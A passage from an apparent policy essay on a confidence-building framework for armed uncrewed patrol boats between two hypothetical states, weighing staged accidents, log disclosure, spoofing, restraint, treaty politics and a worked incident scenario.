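No recorder can detect a staged accident. With the earlier pass rates of 90% for innocent states and 10% for guilty ones, a clean log cut State B's estimate of guilt from 50% to 10%. If a quarter of guilty states stage their accidents and pass as often as innocent ones, guilty states as a group pass 30% of the time, and a clean log lowers the estimate only to 25%. If half do, the estimate falls only to about 36%. Trial results and approvals that State A had sealed in advance might show whether its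 commanders knew the rule was careless, but they would also expose much more of its planning.

Even a short log would reveal to an enemy how far the boat's radar sees, how accurately it measures speed and when the gun fires. State B might provoke an incident just to obtain it. CNAS notes that a rival may force an uncrewed craft to react in order to study its programming. State A could limit the damage by disclosing only the ninety seconds before the burst, because the fingerprints let State B check part of the chain without seeing the rest. It could also show the data only to experts from neutral countries, who would answer a fixed list of questions. State B would then have to trust the experts, and some governments would reject even this limited disclosure. According to CNAS, China tends to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust has to come first. Horowitz also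 worries in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that disclosure might help rivals make their own weapons more reliable.

### Objections to the whole idea

A third party could imitate the framework's messages, for instance by sending State B a false notice in State A's name. Digital signatures largely solve this if the two navies exchange keys beforehand, and a time stamp stops anyone from reusing a genuine message. But signatures do not protect a boat against false radar echoes or satellite signals. Fishing crews will not have keys, so boats must accept distress calls from anybody, even though some may be false.

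Rivals could also exploit restraint. If State B's captains know that the boats never fire first, they may push past them. Horowitz and Scharre recall that navies stopped obeying prize law in the First World War because it required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack. Unlike those submarines, the patrol boats have no crew to lose. The framework also limits only what machines may start by themselves. If a cutter pushes past a boat, an officer of State A can still order a warning shot and take responsibility for it, and State B will know that a person intended it.

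Some governments want rivals to stay unsure what their weapons will do, because uncertainty may deter them. The framework could allow this by letting a state leave a boat out of its declarations. State B would then have no obligation to pause, and no reason to believe that a shot from that boat was an accident.

In open war, most of the framework would lapse. Shugart reports that scenario exercises suggest such measures may be ineffective even in a full-blown crisis, when both sides may want to use uncrewed craft to put pressure on each other without killing anybody. This is a reason to adopt the framework in quiet times, since its purpose is to stop an accident from starting a crisis. Agreements sometimes still have some effect after relations collapse. Several agreements between India and China about their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but the troops mostly fought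 without firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the death toll.

Armed groups will not join the framework, and one of them could launch a boat that looks like State A's. Signed broadcasts would make it easier for State A to disown such a boat, but State B might suspect State A of sending it unsigned in order to disown it. The framework would offer little help here beyond a channel for the two states to dispute who sent the boat. Its advantage is that only two governments need to join, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* lists the number of countries an agreement needs among the factors that determine whether it succeeds.

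Campaigners for a treaty may fear that a framework for managing autonomous weapons would legitimise them. They have reason to worry, because CNAS argues that large-scale deployment of lethal autonomous weapons in the air and at sea looks inevitable, and that confidence-building may be more productive than attempts at a ban. If governments made that argument in Geneva, the framework would become a substitute for law.

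INCSEA did not prevent Washington and Moscow from negotiating arms limits, however, and boats like State A's will have accidents whether or not a treaty follows. Stop Killer Robots (2026) itself urges states to reassert confidence-building as well as rule-making. It also complains that the Geneva talks have not dealt with autonomous weapons that target people. A framework could state that it makes no weapon lawful. Excluding weapons that target people would keep anyone from citing the agreement as accepting them, but their victims would then receive no notice, log or payment. It would be better to apply those duties to every weapon and leave the ban to the treaty negotiators.

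### The patrol boat again

Without the framework, the cutter's crew, racing to a capsized fishing boat, misses the patrol boat's warning because it is watching the people in the water, and the patrol boat fires.

With the framework, State A has declared that its boats may warn and follow but may not fire first. The cutter sends the rescue signal at two kilometres. The boat disarms its gun and alerts the operator, who has about two minutes to look at the video. The cutter goes past and picks up the fishing crew. The signal and the ban on firing first changed the outcome, and neither requires State B to trust a log.

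To see the other components at work, suppose that a technician had loaded last month's rule by mistake, and the boat fired anyway.

| Time after the burst | Without the framework | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | The cutter's captain may shoot at the boat while it is firing | The same |
| First hour | State A's navy reads its records and says nothing. State B has a radar track and a long rivalry to go on | State A reports the time and place, that it has found no order, and that it has disarmed its other boats. State B sees them leave |
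| First day | State A blames a malfunction. State B's ministers doubt it and discuss a strike | The pause holds. State B asks for the log and checks it against the fingerprints it stored |
| Following weeks | Each government publishes its own version | The inquiry finds that the rule on board was not the one State A had deposited. State A pays for the cutter and the injured |

State B may still suspect that somebody loaded the old rule on purpose, and the log cannot rule that out. But State B does know that the other boats are harmless for now, and which rule State A has to remove before they return.

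If an officer had ordered the burst, State A would have to admit it, miss the deadline and lose the pause, or send a false notice and hope that nobody found the second wire. If a third party had fed the boat false signals, the log and the cutter's track would show the cutter in different places, giving the two navies a reason to search for a transmitter together. A staged accident would be the worst case, because State A would report on time, disarm its boats, hand over a genuine log and pay, and State B would have waited a day even though State A had meant to hit its cutter.
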